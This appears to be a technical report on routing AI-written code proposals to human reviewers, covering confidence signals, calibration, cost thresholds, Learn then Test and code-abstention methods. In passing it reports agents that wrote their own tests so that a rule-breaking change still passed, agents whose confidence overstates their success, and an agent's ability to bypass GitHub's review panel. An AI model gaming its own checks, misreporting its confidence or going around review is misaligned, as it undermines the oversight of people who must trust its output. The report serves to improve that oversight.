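# Sending AI Proposals to Human Review: Low Confidence and Disagreement Between Models as Triggers

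## How a pipeline decides which AI proposals a person sees

Software companies increasingly let language models write code changes, and some now let software accept those changes without a person reading them, mainly because there are so many. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise, and that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. In this report, a proposal is a code change or plan that a model has put forward but that has not yet taken effect, and escalating a proposal means sending it to a person instead of accepting it automatically. A pipeline that handles so many proposals needs a rule for choosing which ones to escalate. The rule could depend on whether a model is unsure of its own proposal and whether several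 models disagree about it.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run commands, to fix an error in a company's login service. The agent returns a small patch that passes the project's automatic tests. The pipeline, the software that carries a change from its author into the running product, must either merge the patch or ask an engineer to read it.

A pipeline can't rely on passing tests alone to decide which proposals a person sees, because the agent often writes the tests as well as the code. A practitioner's handbook at freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, describes an agent whose change broke its project's rule about which layers of the program may call which. The tests still passed because the agent had written them to fit the new arrangement. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in generated programs, acknowledges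 that tests a model writes for itself can also be wrong or skip awkward inputs.

### From proposal to record

The code-hosting service GitHub runs a small and complete example of such a pipeline. It handles issues, which are the bug reports and requests that people file against a project. GitHub (2026) added confidence ratings to it in July. The steps below follow GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*.

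An agent proposes a change to a GitHub issue, such as adding a label or closing it, and rates its confidence in the proposal as high, medium or low. This rating is a confidence signal, a number or grade used to estimate how likely a proposal is to be correct. A repository setting fixes the threshold, the confidence below which a proposal goes to a person. By default, only high-confidence changes take effect immediately. The rest wait in a review queue, a panel on the issue where a maintainer accepts or declines each one. In every case, GitHub stores the agent's stated reason so that people can later look up what changed and why.

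This version covers sorting issues, not code. GitHub also warns that it is not a security control, because an agent with permission to edit issues can bypass the panel and make changes directly. An escalation rule therefore works only if the agent has no other way to make the change.

Pipelines for code have the same parts but more checks. In Meta's pipeline, RADAR, most bot-written changes go through three. The first excludes whole areas, such as open-source code and code that falls under financial-reporting law. The second uses a machine-learned score to estimate how likely a change is to cause an incident in the running product, and only the safest 20% or 50% of changes pass, depending on their source. In the third, a language model reads the code, and the change passes only if the model assigns every part of it to a category on a list of safe ones and gives a confidence of at least 8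 out of 10. A change that fails any check goes to an engineer. A change that passes all three is merged after a delay, during which an engineer can still reject it.

Such arrangements spread quickly in 2026. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, adopted a system modelled on RADAR, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). GitHub began letting an AI reviewer's approval count toward merging a pull request (a change submitted for inclusion in a shared codebase), but only if an administrator turns the option on, according to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

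The last part is the record of outcomes, which a team needs to tell how well the other parts work. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a full record, in which the company labels every change that its AI reviewer approves and logs the review comments, the decision, the test results and the merge. Even a full record undercounts escaped errors, the faulty proposals that the pipeline accepted and nobody caught. Engineers give verdicts on the proposals that the pipeline escalates, but a fault in an accepted proposal comes to light only if something breaks or somebody notices. A team can reduce the undercount by also sending engineers a random sample of accepted proposals.

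A team can also run the rule for a while without letting it decide anything, while engineers still judge every proposal, and then compare the rule's decisions with theirs. Anthropic recommends this observe-only mode to most new users of Claude Approvals, its agent for approving code changes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026).

### Four families of signal, and rules about stakes

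There are four kinds of confidence signal. The first comes from inside the model, either from the probabilities it assigned to each token (word fragment) it wrote or from the internal states of its network. The second is agreement among repeated samples. The pipeline gives one model the same job several times and computes self-consistency, the share of samples that give the same answer or behaviour. The third is self-reported confidence, a probability of success that the model outputs in words or figures when asked. The fourth is cross-model disagreement, a difference between the outputs, verdicts or probabilities of two or more models on the same item.

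Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, but the pipeline must have access to them. Drawing repeated samples or running a second model multiplies the computation. For a self-report, the pipeline only has to ask the model how confident it is, which may be why self-reports turn up in products first. Cognition's coding agent Devin, for example, marks its confidence green, yellow or red at the start of a session and again once it has made a plan. When the mark is not green, it asks the developer questions, so the escalation happens before any code exists.

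Another trigger is the harm a wrong change could cause, regardless of confidence. A faulty database migration, which changes how a system stores its data, can destroy records, while a wrong colour on a settings page is only a nuisance. Benjamin Stark describes such a policy at the software company Ona, where a change can skip human review only if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and does not touch, among other things, database migrations, infrastructure settings, or login and permission logic. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a looser method, in which a language model labels each change as high or low risk. Changes involving authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high risk. Changes to 100 or more files or to protected paths always go to a person, whatever the model's label.

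Uncertainty triggers estimate whether a proposal is wrong, while stakes triggers estimate how much an error would matter, and a pipeline can use both. A payment change with 97% confidence may still need human review, while a styling change with 60% may not. Stakes rules also produce errors, at least when a model applies them. Vercel tuned its classifier to err toward the high-risk label because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary review, while a miss lets risky code ship unreviewed. Meta's risk score falls somewhere between the two types, since the chance of an incident reflects both whether the code is wrong and how much depends on it.

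### A thousand proposals a week

To see what a confidence signal does, suppose a pipeline receives 1,000 proposals a week, 200 of them faulty, and its reviewers can check 300. Assume for now that reviewers catch every fault in the proposals they review, although real reviewers miss some.

If the pipeline picks the 300 at random, reviewers should find about 60 faults, because a random 300 contains faults at about the same rate as the whole. The other 140 or so faults are among the 700 proposals the pipeline accepts without review, so about 20% of those are faulty, the same rate as with no review at all. Reviewers fix the faults they find but don't learn which of the other 700 proposals are faulty.

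Now suppose a confidence signal chooses the 300 proposals for review, and they include 120 of the 200 faults. That leaves 80 faults in the 700 accepted proposals, or about 11%. Reviewers find twice as many faults for the same amount of work. They also read 180 proposals with no faults, so most of the signal's alarms are false even though it is useful. A perfect signal would put all 200 faults in the queue and leave room for 100 more proposals. The reviewers therefore have enough time in this example, and safety is limited by how well the signal ranks the proposals.

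Coverage is the share of proposals that the pipeline accepts without human review, here 70%. It means little without the error rate among the accepted proposals. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) plots the two against each other as a risk–coverage curve. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and a better signal gives a lower error rate at the same coverage. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with the effort of a review.

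A team can set the threshold in two ways. It can fix a quota and send the 300 proposals with the lowest confidence each week, whatever their scores. Or it can fix a confidence level, say 90%, and send everything below it, so the length of the queue varies. The signal needs different qualities depending on which method the team uses.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates. When confidence is well calibrated, 80% of the proposals given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks correct proposals above faulty ones, regardless of the signal's absolute values.

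The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the proposals into bands by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap in each band between average confidence and actual success rate, and averages the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the proposals:

ECE = sum over bands of (proposals in band ÷ all proposals) × |success rate − average confidence|

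A score of zero is perfect. The score depends somewhat on how one draws the bands, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) count among the measure's main limits in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct item and one faulty item are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 means that every correct item has higher confidence than every faulty one.

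A signal can have one of these qualities without the other. The table shows four invented signals applied to the same 1,000 proposals, with ECE calculated over ten equal bands.

| Confidence the signal gives | ECE | AUROC | Faults among the 300 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to every proposal | 0 | 0.5 | about 60 |
| 99% to every correct proposal, 98% to every faulty one | 0.19 | 1 | 200 |
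| 60% to 300 proposals (120 faulty), 89% to the other 700 (80 faulty) | about 0 | 0.69 | 120 |
| 95% to every proposal | 0.15 | 0.5 | about 60 |

The signal in the first row is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of all proposals are correct, but it can't help choose which ones to review. The signal in the second row is poorly calibrated because its figures for faulty proposals are much too high. It still ranks every faulty proposal below every correct one, so a review quota of 300 would catch every fault.

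The same two signals both fail with a fixed level of 90%. With the first, the pipeline sends all 1,000 proposals to reviewers who can take only 300. With the second, it merges every proposal, including all 200 faults. A signal therefore needs only discrimination to work with a quota, but it also needs calibration to work with a fixed level. Meta's pipeline uses a percentile for the risk score, which works as a quota, and a fixed level of 8 out of 10 for the language model's score.

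The third row is the useful signal from the running example, reduced to two grades. Its AUROC of 0.69 gives only a rough sense of the scale, because AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, and two signals with the same AUROC can put different numbers of faults into the bottom 300.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two defects to fix. A team with a record of outcomes can check how often proposals marked "95%" succeeded and replace the figure with that rate. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose a learned version of this correction, but they state that if a score carries no information about correctness, remapping that score alone cannot add any. Replacing 95% with 80% would turn the fourth row into the first, but the 300 proposals in the queue would be no better chosen.

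Calibration can also differ between signals from the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its statements about its confidence are poorly calibrated, or the other way round. Measuring the calibration of one signal therefore gives little information about the other.

### Confident errors

In the running example, 80 faults escape. These are confident errors, wrong proposals that the signal passes because it gives them high confidence. They most need human review, since no other part of the pipeline has stopped them and nothing about them prompts a second look.

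Extra reviewers help less than one would expect, because the proposals most likely to be faulty are reviewed first. With the two-grade signal in the third row, the first 300 reviews find 40 faults per hundred. The next hundred would have to come from the 700 proposals that all score 89%, and should find about 11.

Token probabilities can miss an error when a model starts from a wrong idea and continues fluently, with each later token following naturally from the mistake. Srey and colleagues point out that a correct answer can produce an almost identical pattern of uncertainty. Repeated sampling catches occasional slips, but a misreading that recurs in every sample looks like agreement. Disagreement between models is useful mainly because a second model adds information from outside the first, but it gives no warning when both models make the same mistake on an item.

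*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case much like the login patch. An engineer wants an agent to fix an error in an authentication service and asks for the chance of success at each stage. The estimate is 72% before the agent writes any code, 78% partway through and 92% for the finished patch. Another agent, told to look for problems, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails. With an 80% threshold, either of the last two estimates would have been enough to merge it. The rules at Vercel and Ona would probably have sent it to an engineer anyway because it touches authentication, but the same mistake in an ordinary dropdown menu would have been merged without review.

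## Theory: when sending a proposal to a person is worth the cost

Reviewing a proposal takes time whether or not the reviewer finds a fault, while accepting it costs something only if it turns out to be wrong. Let c_l be the cost of one review (the l stands for labour), c_w the cost of one escaped error, and p the probability that the proposal is correct. Assume for now that a review catches every fault. Escalating then costs c_l. Accepting costs nothing if the proposal is right and c_w if it is wrong, which averages out at (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating is cheaper when

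c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

and solving for p gives the rule:

escalate when p < 1 − c_l ÷ c_w

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold is 75% if an error costs four times as much as a review, 90% if it costs ten times as much, and 99% if it costs a hundred times as much. If a review costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and no proposal is worth reviewing.

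The formula also explains why a payment change with 97% confidence may need review while a styling change with 60% may not. If a review takes half an hour, and a faulty payment change takes 50 hours to fix but a faulty styling change takes only one, the thresholds are 99% for the payment change and 50% for the styling change.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that recognize characters and can reject a character instead of guessing. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) credits Chow with the general solution and describes the case used here, in which every error has the same weight, every rejection has a smaller one and correct readings have none. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that one can calculate the error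 rate directly from the reject function, which gives the share of items rejected at each threshold. This works because exact probabilities determine the error rate. For example, of the items with a 90% probability of being correct, one in ten is wrong.

A pipeline only needs to determine whether each proposal's probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection that is penalized a fifth as much as an error. The threshold is then 80%, and it makes no difference whether an item's probability is above 88% or above 96%.

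### What a biased signal costs

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the rule to language-model agents, whose choices often don't follow it. They prove that 1 − c_l ÷ c_w is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost when the confidence figures are perfectly calibrated. They also prove that if every figure is too high or too low by the same amount, expected cost rises with the size of that bias.

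To prove the bias theorem, suppose the signal gives p + µ instead of the true probability p, where µ is the bias. The pipeline escalates when p + µ is below the threshold, that is, when p is below the threshold minus µ. A signal that is 15 points overconfident therefore effectively lowers a 90% threshold to 75%, and the pipeline accepts proposals between 75% and 90% that it should have escalated. If a review takes half an hour and an escaped error loses five hours, accepting a proposal with an 80% chance of being right loses an hour on average, twice the time needed to review it. Underconfidence wastes time too. A bias of minus 5 points effectively raises the threshold to 95%, so reviewers spend half an hour on a proposal with a 93% chance of being right, when accepting it would lose only 0.35 hours on average.

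Small biases do little harm because they misroute only proposals close to the correct threshold, and the loss on each is c_w times the distance between its true probability and that threshold. If proposals are spread evenly over the range, doubling the bias roughly quadruples the total loss, because twice as many proposals are misrouted and each is on average twice as far from the threshold.

A team that knows the size of a constant bias can cancel it by moving the threshold, but biases that differ between kinds of proposal are harder to fix. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A code pipeline could similarly set one threshold for bug fixes and another for database migrations, each based on past outcomes for that kind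 of change.

### The thousand proposals in hours

In the running example, the signal flags 300 of the week's 1,000 proposals, including 120 of the 200 faults. If a review takes 0.5 hours and an error that escapes review wastes 5 hours, the threshold is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.9.

| Scheme | Reviews | Escaped errors | Cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Review a random 300 | 300 | about 140 | about 850 |
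| Review the 300 flagged proposals | 300 | 80 | 550 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Review 300 chosen by a perfect signal | 300 | 0 | 150 |

Reviewing only the 300 flagged proposals takes 450 fewer hours in total than reviewing none, but 50 more than reviewing all of them, which takes 500. The 300 reviews take 150 hours, so escaped errors must take less than 350 hours for the signal to save time over reviewing everything. At 5 hours per error, fewer than 70 of the 200 faults can escape, so the signal must flag more than 130 of them, and it currently flags 120.

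The formula gives the same answer. About 89% of the 700 unflagged proposals are correct, just under the 90% threshold, so the pipeline should escalate them too. The flagging scheme does worse because its quota of 300 was based on the reviewers' capacity rather than the costs.

The same signal can be worth using at other costs. Reviewing only the 300 flagged proposals is better than reviewing none when an error costs more than 2.5 times as much as a review, and better than reviewing all of them when an error costs less than 8.75 times as much. Those ratios correspond to thresholds of 60% and about 89%, which are the success rates in the signal's two groups. When the threshold lies between them, only the flagged proposals are worth reviewing. Outside that range, the signal doesn't help, because the team should treat all 1,000 proposals alike.

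So a signal can separate faulty proposals from correct ones well and still be useless to a team, depending on how much time the team loses to an escaped error. If it loses 50 hours, the threshold is 99%, and the signal is useful only if it can pick out a group of proposals in which fewer than one in a hundred is faulty.

### A fixed number of reviews

Reviewing every proposal takes 500 hours a week. If the reviewers have only 150 hours, the realistic option with the lowest total hours is to use the signal to choose the best 300 proposals to review. Choosing 300 at random brings the total to about 850 hours, and using the signal instead saves 300 hours a week.

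In selective prediction, the general form of this problem, a model answers some items and abstains on the others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of stating it. A team can assign a cost to each rejection, as in the formula above. It can set a maximum error rate for accepted items and accept as many as possible. Or it can fix the coverage and minimize the error rate among accepted items. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts items below some level of risk and rejects those above it. They differ only in how the level is found. It comes from the costs in the first version and from the budget in the third, so a team that fixes coverage never has to put a figure on an escaped error.

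Franc and colleagues also prove that discrimination is enough for a review quota, because a team can build the best rule from any score that ranks the items correctly by risk.

Their rule also covers ties, which are common when a model gives round figures. If the reviewers could take 400 proposals instead of 300, the rule would give each of the 700 proposals that score 89% a six-in-seven chance of being accepted and escalate the rest.

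Comparing review time with expected damage still helps a team decide whether its review budget is large enough. Each extra review of a proposal from the 89% group takes 0.5 hours and prevents about 0.57 hours of expected damage, so more reviewing would save slightly more time than it takes. With a better signal, the proposals left unreviewed would be safer, and extra reviews could take more time than they save.

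### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Real reviewers miss faults, and sometimes they replace correct work with something worse. If the outcome after review is right with probability q, escalating costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, and the rule becomes:

escalate when p < q − c_l ÷ c_w

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a cost of the same form, a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed amount for asking the expert. If the reviewer is always right, q is 1 and the formula reduces to the original. If q is 95%, the threshold falls from 90% to 85% with the costs in the running example.

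*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) named this approach learning to defer. Earlier methods applied the same fixed penalty to every item that a model declined to decide. Madras and colleagues prove that this is the special case in which the person has the same loss on every item. In their example of the general case, a model that detects skin cancer is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should decide those cases itself, despite its uncertainty.

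Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if the expert's time is not counted, the model should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. Under this rule, 60% confidence is no reason to escalate if the reviewer would be right only half the time. If the expert's time is counted, the expert's chance of being right must exceed the model's by some margin, which is ten percentage points in the running example. Mozannar and Sontag also let this margin vary from case to case, which suits code because a 900-line change takes longer to read than a 10-line one.

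Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that if a person can review only a fixed share of the items, the best policy is to send those where the model's expected error exceeds the person's by the most. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right about one proposal and the reviewer 55%, while for another the figures are 80% and 99%. The second proposal should go to the reviewer first, even though the model is much more confident about it.

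These papers assume that the person answers the question from scratch, whereas a code reviewer starts from the proposal and looks for faults. For code review, it is simpler to let d be the share of faults that reviewers catch and assume that they never spoil a correct change. A review then saves d × (1 − p) × c_w on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − c_l ÷ (d × c_w). If reviewers catch 70% of faults, the threshold is about 86%.

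That is enough to reverse the result of the running example. Full review now catches 140 faults and misses 60, for a total of 500 + 300 = 800 hours. Reviewing only the 300 flagged proposals catches 84 faults and misses 116, for a total of 150 + 580 = 730 hours. Reviewing only flagged proposals takes the fewest hours when reviewers catch between 25% and 87.5% of the faults they see. Below 25%, no review takes the fewest. The case for full review weakens as reviewers catch fewer faults, so a team needs at least a rough estimate of its reviewers' catch rate to choose a threshold.

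Applying the full theory takes more data than most teams have. To estimate how well a person would do on each proposal, a team needs a record of reviewers' decisions on proposals whose true outcome is known. Okati and colleagues prove that a model trained to work alone is usually not the best one to pair with a person, because it is also fitted to items that the person will handle. A team that buys access to a finished model can't retrain it to fit its reviewers and can adjust only the escalation rule. The experiments in these papers don't cover code review. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers; Mozannar and Sontag used images, chest X-rays and offensive language; and Okati and colleagues used content moderation and scientific discovery.

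### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A confidence figure of 90% is reliable only if about 90% of the proposals given that figure turn out to be correct. A team can set thresholds without assuming this by testing them on a calibration set, a collection of past proposals whose outcomes it knows. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for this that works with any model and any signal.

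Suppose the team wants at most 5% of accepted proposals to be faulty, and will tolerate a 10% risk of missing that target because the calibration set is unrepresentative. The method then works as follows.

1. Before looking at any outcomes, the team lists candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. It applies the strictest threshold to the calibration set and counts the accepted proposals and the faulty ones among them.
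3. It calculates a p-value, which here is the chance of seeing so few faults if the true fault rate were 5%.
4. If the p-value is 10% or less, the threshold passes and the team tries the next one. At the first failure it stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

With invented counts, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Accepted | Faulty | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
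| 98% | 60 | 0 | 0.05 | passes |
| 95% | 100 | 1 | 0.04 | passes |
| 90% | 200 | 8 | 0.33 | fails |

The team would use the 95% threshold. Only 4% of the proposals accepted at the 90% threshold were faulty, but that threshold fails because, if the true fault rate were 5%, a result that low would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order matters because a team that tried twenty and kept the best-looking one would often pick one that looked good only by chance. The Bonferroni correction also guards against this, by dividing the permitted risk by the number of thresholds. With twenty candidates, each would need a p-value of 0.5% or less, and none of the three in the table would pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues found fixed-order testing much more powerful in their experiments.

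The guarantee limits errors however poor the signal is, but it doesn't limit the number of reviews. With a poor signal, even strict thresholds let through too many faults, so the method returns a threshold with low coverage, or finds no threshold and the pipeline has to escalate everything. The method can also bound an average loss instead of a count, as long as each loss lies between 0 and 1. A team could count a destroyed database as 1 and a misplaced button as 0.05.

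Certifying a low error rate requires many labels. Even if the team finds no faults, it needs 45 accepted proposals in the calibration set to certify a rate of 5% and 230 to certify 1%.

*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) aims for a guarantee of this kind for generated programs. Its system either returns a program or answers "I don't know", limiting the share of wrong programs among those it returns while returning as many as possible. It uses generated unit tests to judge which programs are wrong, so the guarantee depends on the quality of those tests.

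### Declining tasks that a model is likely to fail

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, use Learn then Test to decide whether a model should attempt a programming task at all. Their system, CodeRefuser, estimates the chance that several attempts at the task would all fail. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them are correct, the chance that k programs drawn at random are all wrong is

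number of ways to choose k from the n − c wrong programs ÷ number of ways to choose k from all n

By default k is 3 and the tolerance is 20%. If 4 out of 10 programs are correct, the chance is 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%, and the model should attempt the task. If only 3 are correct, it rises to 29%, and the model should decline.

For calibration tasks, trusted tests show which programs are correct. New tasks have no trusted tests, so CodeRefuser has the model write 64 programs and 64 test cases, runs every program on every test, and groups programs that give identical outputs. One version of the rule accepts the task if some group contains a large enough share of the programs, and another accepts it if the programs aren't spread over too many groups. Learn then Test sets the cut-offs.

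The generated tests can make correct programs appear to disagree. Suppose the task is to compute a Fibonacci number and one test supplies a negative input, which the task doesn't cover. One correct program may raise an error, another may return zero, and a third may run until it crashes. CodeRefuser therefore removes tests that crash most programs and some of the tests that produce the most varied outputs.

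Zhou and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and MBPP, a set of nearly 1,000. They also set the cut-offs on MBPP and applied them to HumanEval. The table gives precision on HumanEval for the version that looks for a large group. Precision is the share of declined tasks that the model should have declined.

| Model | Calibrated on HumanEval | Calibrated on MBPP |
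|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73% | 41% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 92% | 92% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 61% | 72% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rules transfer well. This holds for three of the models, but for Qwen2.5-Coder more than half of the refusals after the switch were needless. Individual figures are noisy, since calibration on HumanEval left only about 66 of its problems for testing. Needless refusals waste reviewers' time but don't let errors through, and the risk on accepted tasks stayed mostly below the tolerance after the switch. Still, both benchmarks consist of short, self-contained Python functions, so moving from one to the other is a much smaller change than moving to a new company's code.

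The choice of signal greatly affected coverage. On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeRefuser met the 20% tolerance by declining about 30% of tasks, while a rule based on token probabilities had to decline more than 80%.

The guarantee is weaker than it may look to a team that merges code. With three attempts (k = 3) and a tolerance of 20%, the model may accept a task that it gets right only about 42% of the time, because all three attempts at such a task fail about one time in five. A pipeline that merges the first attempt needs k = 1. The average also counts declined tasks as zero risk. If a model declines 30% of tasks, an average failure rate of 20% over all tasks allows a rate of about 29% over the accepted ones. Zhou and colleagues also state the guarantee for each task, but Learn then Test bounds only the average.

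### Returning part of a program

Declining a task discards everything the model wrote, including the correct parts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes RisCoSet, which keeps the more certain parts of a program and leaves a gap for the rest. RisCoSet guarantees, with high confidence, that at least a chosen share of these partial programs can be completed into a correct one.

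RisCoSet works on the program's syntax tree, in which each node is a piece of code such as a loop, a comparison or a variable. It gives each node an uncertainty based on the probability the model assigned to that node. Then it removes as few nodes as it can to keep the total uncertainty of the rest under a limit. Removing a node also removes everything beneath it, and by default the removed nodes must form a single branch.

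RisCoSet uses the calibration set to choose the limit. For each task, the model writes 20 extra programs, and tests identify the correct ones. A partial program counts as a failure if none of the known correct programs fits it. Learn then Test finds the limits that keep the failure rate within the tolerance, and RisCoSet uses the one that preserves the most code.

Xu and colleagues ran RisCoSet with DeepSeek-Coder-33B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama 3.1 70B on HumanEval, MBPP and introductory problems from APPS. Averaged over 100 random splits of each benchmark, the share of partial programs with a correct completion stayed above the target. At a tolerance of 15%, RisCoSet removed 24.5% less code on MBPP and 20.3% less on APPS than the best earlier method.

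A method can always meet the guarantee by deleting enough of a program, because an empty program can be completed into anything. In one set of runs on MBPP, 88.5% of the partial programs had a correct completion, but the partial programs had lost an average of 72% of their nodes. When Xu and colleagues tolerated more mistakes in the calibration labels, which loosens the guarantee, the average loss fell to 3%, but only 66.5% of the partial programs had a correct completion.

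The gap is useful in a review queue because it shows an engineer where to look. Xu and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the effort of manual review, but they didn't test it with reviewers. An engineer who read only the gap would miss any fault in the code that RisCoSet kept.

### What the guarantees assume

Learn then Test, CodeRefuser and RisCoSet all assume that calibration and future items are independent draws from the same distribution. In a pipeline, this means next month's proposals must resemble the calibration set in difficulty, mix of tasks and how the signal relates to correctness.

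A new model breaks the assumption even if the tasks stay the same. Suppose the old model's wrong programs usually differed from one another, so a large group of matching programs was good evidence that they were correct. If the new model tends to repeat the same mistake across samples, its faulty proposals also form large groups and pass the old threshold. The fault rate among accepted proposals could then double without any drop in the scores.

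Agreement between programs may be good evidence on short functions but poor evidence in a new codebase with unwritten rules that the model has never seen. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such a change in tasks could weaken their guarantee. They add that their method needs tasks with deterministic outputs, which many interactive systems don't have, and that they tested it only on Python.

Independence can fail even when the model and codebase stay the same. If an agent makes the same edit in 40 files and submits 40 proposals, one misunderstanding can make all of them wrong. The p-value is calculated as if they were 40 separate pieces of evidence, when they are closer to one.

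The calibration set must also include proposals like those the pipeline accepts, because the guarantee applies to accepted proposals. A team that calibrates only on its review queue measures the fault rate of the wrong group, which is another reason to check a random sample of accepted proposals.

After a change of model or codebase, the team has to collect new labels. Until it has enough, it can escalate every proposal or run the rule in observe-only mode. At half an hour per review, the minimum of 45 labels for a 5% target takes about 23 hours, and the 230 for a 1% target take 115 hours. Those figures assume that the reviewers find no faults, because even one fault among the 45 would be too many.

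## Benchmark tests of signals read from inside the model

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A 40-token patch therefore comes with 40 probabilities, one for each token chosen, which the pipeline has to combine into one score.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to replace the login service's fixed limit on failed attempts with a setting:

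```diff
 def may_try_again(failed_attempts):
-    return failed_attempts < 3
+    return failed_attempts <= MAX_ATTEMPTS
```

The new line should still contain "<", because "<=" gives an attacker one extra guess at a password. Suppose the model gave "<=" a probability of 55%, "<" 44% and one other token 1%. Also suppose it gave each of the patch's other 39 tokens a probability of 99%, with a single alternative at 1%.

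The most common score is the average log-probability:

average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Raising e to this power turns it back into a probability per token. A pipeline can also take the plain average of the 40 probabilities, or only the lowest one. Entropy also takes in the candidates that the model didn't pick. At each position it is

entropy = − sum over candidates of p × log p

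which is zero if one candidate has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. A pipeline can average the entropy over every position or, as top-5 entropy does, over only the five positions where it is highest.

| Score | Patch with all 40 tokens at 99% | Patch with the doubtful "<=" |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, as a probability | 0.990 | 0.976 |
| Average token probability | 0.990 | 0.979 |
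| Lowest token probability | 0.990 | 0.550 |
| Entropy averaged over all tokens | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| Top-5 entropy | 0.056 | 0.192 |

Averaging over the whole patch almost hides the doubtful token, especially in longer patches. In a 400-token patch with the same single doubtful token, the first score would be 0.989. That token still changes the lowest probability and top-5 entropy a lot.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, examined code written by 14 models and found that most token probabilities were high but a few were far lower. A low probability doesn't always mean a likely error, though. If "total" and "count" would both be correct names for a variable, the model may split its probability between them.

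Lin and colleagues note that a team generally can't compute such scores for closed models available only through a commercial interface.

### How well token entropy ranks programs

*Code Is More Than Text* tests top-5 entropy alongside two signals that don't use the model's probabilities. For the first, the model writes ten plans in plain language, and the score measures how similar their steps are. For the second, the model writes ten tests, and the score is the share that its program passes. The experiments ran five open models from 2024 and 2025 on Python problems from HumanEval, MBPP and two difficulty levels of APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests, which the model never saw.

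A weighted combination of the three signals reached an average AUROC of 0.776, against 0.696 for the best earlier method on each model. The paper's results for each model show where the gain comes from:

| Signal | Average AUROC over five models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy averaged over all tokens | 0.56 | 0.48–0.66 |
| Top-5 entropy | 0.66 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Similarity of plans | 0.67 | 0.64–0.72 |
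| Best earlier method for each model | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Self-written tests | 0.75 | 0.74–0.76 |
| All three new signals | 0.78 | 0.75–0.80 |

Using only the five most uncertain tokens works clearly better than averaging over all of them, as the example suggests. But top-5 entropy alone is worse than the best earlier methods, and most of the improvement from combining it with tests comes from the tests. In a separate check with Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, removing the tests from the combination lowered AUROC by 13 points, while removing entropy lowered it by 0.2 points.

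Entropy did best with Qwen3-14B. Its AUROC of 0.728 matched that of the best earlier method, which compares ten sampled programs, and it took 2.29 seconds per problem instead of 7.10. But top-5 entropy scored only 0.59 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 0.60 with Qwen3-32B. Even with Qwen3-14B, its score ranged from 0.81 on the easier APPS problems to 0.57 on MBPP, so a team would have to test it on its own model and tasks.

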